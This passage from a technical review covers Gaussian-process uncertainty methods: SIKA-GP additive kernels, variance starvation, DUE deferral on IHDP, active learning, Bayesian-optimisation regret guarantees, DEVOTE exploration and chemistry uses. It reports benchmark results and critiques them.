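Each feature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then needs only its own grid of M = 2ᴸ + 1 equally spaced points. The kernel is the Laplace kernel exp(−θ|x − x′|), where 1/θ is the length scale. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with this kernel have a Markov property, so once we know the values at two neighbouring grid points, values outside that interval give no further information about the function between them.

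This allows a construction from coarse to fine:

1. Two functions that cover the whole range set the values at 0 and 1.
2. A bump centred on ½, which falls to zero at 0 and 1, adjusts the value in the middle.
3. Two bumps of half the width adjust the values at ¼ and ¾, and so on for L levels.

Each function has an independent standard normal weight under the prior. At any input, only one bump per level is nonzero, so the program evaluates L + 2 functions instead of M, which is 9 for 129 grid points and 12 for 1,025. The program finds the nonzero bumps by rounding and never inverts a kernel matrix. For a given grid, the prior is identical to that of the dense version. The posterior is a further approximation because it treats the weights as independent.

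### The variance between grid points

The SIKA-GP prior keeps only the part of the function that the grid values explain, as the subset of regressors does. The Laplace kernel is simple enough to work out the missing residual variance. For an input at distances a and b from its two neighbouring grid points, it is

$$r = \frac{2\sinh(\theta a)\sinh(\theta b)}{\sinh(\theta(a+b))}$$

This is zero at the grid points and largest halfway between them, where it equals tanh(θ/(2(M − 1))). As a share of the prior variance, the largest loss is:

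| Grid points | Length scale = full range | One tenth of the range | One hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 85% | 100% |
| 129 | 0.4% | 4% | 37% |
| 1,025 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

If the data have determined the values at both neighbouring grid points, SIKA-GP has no uncertainty left between them, while an exact GP without data there keeps a variance of r. This hardly matters with 129 points and a moderate length scale, and adding r back would take a few extra operations per feature. Because the bumps are local, data in one part of a feature's range leave the narrow bumps elsewhere at their prior variance, so starvation is much less of a problem than with random Fourier features.

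The additive structure can do more damage. Take two features and noise-free measurements of f at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square. The value at the fourth corner follows exactly, because

$$f(0,1) = f(0,0) + f(1,1) - f(1,0)$$

for any sum of one-dimensional functions. The additive GP therefore has zero variance at a corner where it has no data. A GP with a short-scale RBF kernel on both features would return nearly the full prior variance. An unfamiliar input whose features are individually ordinary but combined in a new way can thus look familiar. Zhao and colleagues list the Laplace kernel and the fixed grid as their method's limitations, but not this one.

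### SIKA-GP on images and text

Zhao and colleagues compared SIKA-GP with stochastic variational DKL and with DAK, a dense version of the additive layer from an earlier paper. All the layers used about 129 grid points per feature. In the table below, the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 was trained together with its GP layer from the start, while the ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100 was pretrained.

| Task | Layer | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Training time per epoch |
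|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Variational DKL | 94.3% | 0.26 | 0.041 | 47 s |
| CIFAR-10 | DAK | 94.5% | 0.28 | 0.043 | 35 s |
| CIFAR-10 | SIKA-GP | 94.8% | 0.27 | 0.041 | 17 s |
| CIFAR-100 | Variational DKL | 76.3% | 0.96 | 0.037 | 42 s |
| CIFAR-100 | DAK | 76.1% | 0.99 | 0.042 | 36 s |
| CIFAR-100 | SIKA-GP | 76.6% | 0.94 | 0.035 | 20 s |

SIKA-GP cut training time per epoch by 44% to 63%, with similar scores. The gain in prediction time was smaller on CIFAR-10, where SIKA-GP took 4.5 seconds and the other two methods took about 6.

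SIKA-GP is still much slower to train than a network without a GP. On CIFAR-100, an epoch took 9 seconds for a plain ResNet-34 and 36 seconds for SIKA-GP trained from scratch. SIKA-GP halved the plain network's ECE, from 0.087 to 0.043, but its NLL was worse (1.25 against 1.03). Only the version that began with a trained network beat the plain network on both ECE and NLL.

On CIFAR-100, a dense layer reached 77.4% accuracy with an RBF kernel and 76.1% with a Laplace kernel, though the RBF kernel had a higher ECE. Adding grid points beyond three made little difference to accuracy, which was 94.6% on CIFAR-10 with 5 points and 94.8% with 1,025. These are ordinary test images, and the network can adapt its features to a coarse grid, so the result doesn't show how much variance a coarse grid loses on unfamiliar inputs.

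For text, Zhao and colleagues put the layers on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and used CLINC's out-of-scope requests as the unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 0.859 for SIKA-GP, 0.849 for DAK and 0.841 for variational DKL, each with a spread of about 0.008, and an epoch took 3.4, 6.2 and 9.4 minutes respectively. The comparison doesn't include DistilBERT with an ordinary softmax layer. In the SNGP experiments on CLINC, plain BERT reached 0.897. The encoders and uncertainty scores differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that a faster additive GP detects unfamiliar requests better than a plain softmax would.

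## Experiments in which decisions depend on the uncertainty

Calibration scores and AUROC measure a model's performance on a fixed set of test inputs. When a system acts on its uncertainty, an error in the variance can change what it does, and therefore which data it collects next. Suppose an optimiser has tried option A many times and has never tried option B. An exact GP gives A a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and gives B a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A common rule picks the option with the highest mean plus two standard deviations. This sum is 0.6 for A and 2.0 for B, so the optimiser tries B.

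If variance starvation has shrunk B's standard deviation to 0.2, B scores 0.4 and the optimiser stays with A. Further trials of A provide no information about B, so the optimiser may never find that B was better. An overestimate usually does less harm, because the optimiser tries B and the measurement reduces the variance. A test set drawn from the collected data would contain only A and would not reveal either error.

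### Passing uncertain cases to an expert

The simplest decision that depends on uncertainty is whether to act on a prediction or hand the case to a person. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUE on this decision with the IHDP benchmark, which has about 750 records from an American programme for premature infants. The task is to predict how much each child gains from the treatment. Nobody can observe the same child both with and without treatment, so the benchmark combines the children's real characteristics with simulated outcomes, for which the true effect is known.

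The model should be uncertain about children of a kind that the data contain only with treatment, or only without it. DUE predicts both outcomes, and the variance of the effect is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x,1) - f(x,0)] = \mathrm{Var}[f(x,1)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(x,0)] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[f(x,1), f(x,0)]$$

The variance of the effect depends strongly on the covariance between the two outcomes. If both outcomes have variance 1, the effect has variance 0.2 when their correlation is 0.9 and variance 2 when they are uncorrelated. A GP gives this covariance in one pass through the network.

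In each of 1,000 trials, every model set aside the test cases with the most uncertain effects and was scored by its root-mean-square error on the rest. The models deferred 10% of cases in the standard version and 50% in a harder version, where the test children differ systematically from the training children. The control deferred the same number of cases at random.

| Model | Standard, random deferral | Standard, by uncertainty | Shifted, random deferral | Shifted, by uncertainty |
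|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression trees (BART) | 1.90 | 1.60 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Network with dropout sampling | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |

The random columns show that DUE's lead comes partly from better predictions. In the standard version, its uncertainty also helped more than the other methods' did, cutting the error by 47%, against 33% for the ensemble. If the averages are treated as if they came from one test set, the tenth of cases that DUE deferred held about three quarters of its squared error, and the tenth that the ensemble deferred held about 60%. Under the shift, the dropout network's uncertainty cut its error by the largest share, 45% against 36% for DUE, so DUE's lead there comes more from its predictions.

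The test is also small, with about 75 test children per trial, so deferring 10% removes seven or eight of them. All the trials reuse the same records. With about 470 training records, an exact GP on the network's features would have been easy to compute. DUE had 100 inducing points, roughly one for every five records, so the result gives little information about inducing points on large datasets. The comparison doesn't include a model with random Fourier features, and the benchmark drops the deferred cases instead of passing them to an expert.

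Van Amersfoort and colleagues also plot one run in which the dropout network's 95% intervals missed the true effect for two children. Calibrated 95% intervals should miss about four in 75, so two misses aren't evidence of overconfidence.

### Choosing which labels to collect

Unlike deferral, active learning feeds the model's choices back into its training. The model picks the unlabelled examples it would learn most from, someone labels them, and the model trains again. In work that followed DUE, *Uncertainty Estimation* (van Amersfoort, 2022) applies active learning to treatment effects, where the obvious way to choose examples works poorly.

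The obvious choice is the child whose treatment effect is most uncertain. Suppose a treated child belongs to a group with many treated children and no untreated ones. The variance might be 0.01 for the treated outcome and 1 for the untreated one, and about 1.01 for the effect. A second child belongs to a mixed group, with variance 0.3 for each outcome and 0.6 for the effect. The rule picks the first child, but that child's label reveals only a treated outcome, which the model already knows. Van Amersfoort's criterion is instead

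$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f(x,t)]\;\mathrm{Var}[f(x,1) - f(x,0)]}{\mathrm{Var}[f(x,t')]}$$

where t is the treatment the child received and t′ is the other one. It gives the first child 0.01 and the second 0.6.

Van Amersfoort ran this with DUE on a synthetic dataset, on IHDP and on a task built from images of digits:

| Dataset | Initial labels | Labels per round | Rounds | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
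| Synthetic | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10,000 |
| IHDP | 100 | 10 | 38 | 471 |
| Digit images | 250 | 50 | 55 | 35,000 |

Criteria that targeted reducible uncertainty reached lower errors than random selection on all three datasets. The combined criterion was significantly better than the plain variance of the observed outcome on two of them. On IHDP the advantage can only be temporary, because starting with 100 labels and adding ten in each of 38 rounds uses up the whole pool of 471, so every criterion ends with the same data. All the criteria used DUE as the model, so the experiment compares ways of using its variance and doesn't test whether another model's variance would work as well.

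Selecting labels in batches also requires knowing how the uncertainties of different examples are related, because the ten most uncertain examples may be near-copies of one another. For a GP with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, one label gives 1.20 nats of information about the function, two labels at the same input give 1.52, and two at unrelated inputs give 2.40. Adding up the individual scores would give 2.40 for either pair. Van Amersfoort found that, for dropout networks on a dataset of repeated handwritten digits, picking the ten highest individual scores did worse than picking at random. Scoring the batch jointly fixed this problem. A GP layer can also score batches jointly, using its posterior covariance between inputs, which calibration scores and AUROC don't measure.

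### Bayesian optimisation and bandits

Bayesian optimisation searches for the maximum of a function that is slow or expensive to measure, such as the accuracy of a network as a function of its training settings. It fits a GP to the trials so far and uses the GP's mean μ and variance v to choose the next one. GP-UCB, a standard rule, picks the input with the highest value of μ(x) + βv(x)^½, where β sets the weight on exploring. Thompson sampling draws one function from the posterior and tries the input that maximises it. A bandit problem is the same task with the emphasis on the rewards earned along the way. The usual measure of performance is regret, the sum of how far each trial fell short of the best possible one. If regret grows more slowly than the number of trials T, the average shortfall goes to zero.

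An optimiser searches the whole space for maxima, so it favours the points where an approximation overestimates the most. Wang and colleagues encountered variance starvation while working on this problem. With 1,000 Fourier features and a one-dimensional function, the confidence bounds were reasonable after 100 observations and worse after 1,000. After 5,000, the variance was very small compared with the mean, unlike that of an exact GP fitted to the same data. They warn that variance starvation becomes serious once the number of observations approaches the number of features.

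They split the input space at random into boxes and fit a separate GP in each one, so every GP has more features than observations. In one experiment this made inference 400 times faster than the best earlier method, and it could handle tens of thousands of observations within minutes. They also doubted that inducing points suit this setting, arguing that these work when inputs have few dimensions and many observations are redundant, which is seldom true of high-dimensional optimisation. The earlier tests of sparse GPs that they cite used fewer than 80 trials.

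*Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-making in Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2022) likewise finds that "variance starvation" is especially pronounced in Bayesian optimisation. It calls the name misleading, because a model with too few features can also produce error bars that are far too wide. *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) identifies pathwise conditioning as the remedy. This method suits Thompson sampling because each sample is a whole function.

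#### What the guarantees require

*Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* proves regret bounds for two approximations and shows why the same proof fails for random Fourier features. Let ε be the largest error of the approximate kernel over the input space. With Fourier features, the true function at trial t lies within

$$\beta_t\,\tilde v(x)^{1/2} + O\big(\varepsilon^{1/2}\,t^2\big)$$

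of the approximate mean, where ṽ is the approximate variance. The second term is an error that the variance doesn't cover. Over T trials it adds up to about ε^½T³, so the proof needs ε to shrink like 1/T⁶. The error of random features shrinks only as 1/√D, which would require D of order T¹², or 10³⁶ features for a thousand trials. This is a failure of the proof, and doesn't show that random features always give bad regret.

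Mojmír Mutný and Andreas Krause introduced quadrature features to Bayesian optimisation in 2018. The error of these features falls exponentially with the number of nodes per coordinate. For a thousand trials, the theorem requires 108 nodes per coordinate, and more if the length scale is very short.

The Nyström method builds features from a subset of the observed inputs, which serve as inducing points, and adds the residual variance back to avoid variance starvation. Calandriello and colleagues redraw the subset after every trial, keeping each input with a probability proportional to its current variance, so the approximate variance stays within a constant factor of the exact one with high probability. With a fixed subset, the residual could keep the variance high at inputs the optimiser has already measured, so the optimiser could keep returning to them.

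| Approximation | Kernels covered | Features for 1,000 trials | Regret with finite noise variance, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | Stationary | About 10³⁶ | No useful bound from this proof |
| Quadrature Fourier features | RBF, on a unit cube | 216 for d = 1, 23,000 for d = 2, 2.5 million for d = 3 | (ln T)^(d+1) √T |
| Nyström with the residual | Any stationary kernel | At most one per trial | γ_T √T, times logarithms |

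Here γ_T is the most information that T trials can give about the function. For the RBF kernel it grows like (ln T)^(d+1), and for rough kernels in many dimensions it grows so fast that the bound can exceed T.

These guarantees are asymptotic. If the regret per trial is at most 1, a bound on total regret is useful only when it is below the number of trials, T. With its constants omitted, the quadrature bound drops below T only after about 5,500 trials for d = 1 and about 25 million for d = 2.

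The constants in the Nyström theorem are also large. To keep the variance within 22% of the exact value with 95% confidence over a thousand trials, the theorem requires keeping each input as an inducing point with probability 7,800 times its variance, capped at 1. With prior and noise variances of 1, the variance at an input is still about 0.001 after a thousand trials there, so the probability stays at 1 for every input and the method is an exact GP. Inputs can be dropped only in runs longer than about 9,000 trials.

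The experiments in that paper used far fewer features than the theory requires, with 32 for a one-dimensional problem over 20,000 trials. The Nyström and quadrature approximations still had lower regret than a GP-UCB variant with the exact kernel, and Nyström did no worse than quadrature. However, the noise had heavy tails, and the methods also differed in how they cut off extreme rewards, so the results don't isolate the effect of approximating the variance. The synthetic functions had 100 possible inputs, and the real tasks had 29 stocks and 41 light sensors. None of the comparisons included plain random Fourier features.

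### Exploration in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions determine which states it visits, so an error in its uncertainty estimates can keep it from ever reaching the informative ones. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) presents DEVOTE, an exploration method that uses random Fourier features to build random prior functions and never computes a GP posterior from them.

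Each prior g is a fixed random network, the sum of 1,024 random cosines scaled by √(2/1,024). With that many terms, g is close to a draw from a GP with an RBF kernel. A second network c is trained to output −g at the states and actions the agent has tried, so the remainder g + c is close to zero there. Elsewhere c is not trained to match −g, so a large remainder indicates unfamiliar states and actions. DEVOTE averages the absolute remainders from eight such priors. If the remainders are Gaussian, this average has a standard error of about 27% of its mean.

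Pathwise conditioning also uses random features only for the prior, but its correction is guaranteed to vanish far from the data. A trained network's correction might not vanish there, because the network could generalise too far.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues first tested the priors on eight regression datasets. They sorted each dataset by an input, hid the middle third, and measured how well the uncertainty separated familiar points from hidden points with large errors. They also measured the correlation between uncertainty and error over all test points, and repeated the test on data from a known GP.

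| Model | AUROC, eight datasets | Correlation with error, eight datasets | Correlation with error, GP data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| Random ReLU networks as priors | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Random cosines, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Random cosines, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

The cosine priors were best at detecting gaps in the data, while the ensemble's uncertainty tracked error size better on the real datasets. The ReLU priors were nearly straight lines over the GP task's input range. Matching a line at a few clusters of data almost determines it between the clusters, so the uncertainty there collapses. Random cosines vary between the clusters, and the length scale controls how much.

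An exploring agent also needs to know which actions lead towards unfamiliar states later on. DEVOTE trains a separate network to predict the discounted sum of future remainders as a measure of novelty, and the agent picks actions for which expected reward plus novelty is high. Earlier methods of this kind learned reward and uncertainty with one loss, which mixed the random prior into the reward signal. Diaz-Bone and colleagues split the loss into parts. On a simulated cart and pole, this made the uncertainty better at identifying rarely visited states and at tracking value errors. On a simulated running cheetah, it helped only at length scales of 2.5 or more.

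They compared the complete method, DEVOTE, with four others, using five random seeds per task. With rewards removed, DEVOTE visited more of the state space than the rest in a spiral maze and on the cheetah, and tied with the best of them in a grid puzzle called DeepSea. It also had the highest return on two tasks with hard-to-find goals, walking a four-legged robot around a wall and placing a cube with a robot arm.

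The cosine priors account for only part of this. Replacing them hurt most on the cheetah and mattered little in DeepSea, where each state has its own input coordinate and almost any random prior works. In the spiral maze, the largest effect came from periodically resetting part of the networks' weights so that the networks could keep adapting as the unexplored region moved. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also chose the length scale for each task from four candidates in a preliminary sweep, which gives DEVOTE some advantage over methods with shared settings. The inputs had at most 31 coordinates, plus one-hot codes for DeepSea. With camera images, an RBF kernel on the raw input would have the same problem as in classification, and they list visual inputs as future work.

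### Evidence from practical use

These experiments on medical, robotic and optimisation tasks provide only laboratory evidence, because they all use simulators or existing datasets. None of them used a GP layer to decide which patient a doctor should see, which post a moderator should review or when a car should brake. They also didn't use one to score a language model's answers or to route questions between models.

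Computational chemistry is closer to everyday use, although the GP takes molecular distances directly as input and doesn't use a deep network. To estimate how fast a reaction runs, chemists search for the energy barrier between two arrangements of atoms, and each energy calculation can take minutes to hours. *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Goswami, 2026) describes fitting a GP during each search and using it to choose the next calculation. A search then takes about 30 calculations instead of hundreds, and researchers have validated the kernel on more than 500 reactions.

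These searches rarely need an approximation. Each calculation returns the energy and three force components per atom, so 30 calculations on 20 atoms give 1,830 values, few enough for an exact GP to handle. Goswami includes random Fourier features as an optional extension for larger problems.

Goswami also limits how the variance is used. It can stop a search that has reached a region with too few calculations, and help choose between candidate points along a reaction path. It doesn't determine whether to accept each proposed step, because a small variance indicates only that the point is close to earlier data under the fitted kernel, not that the predicted energy is right. A separate cap on how far the atoms may move in one step limits the damage when the variance is wrong.
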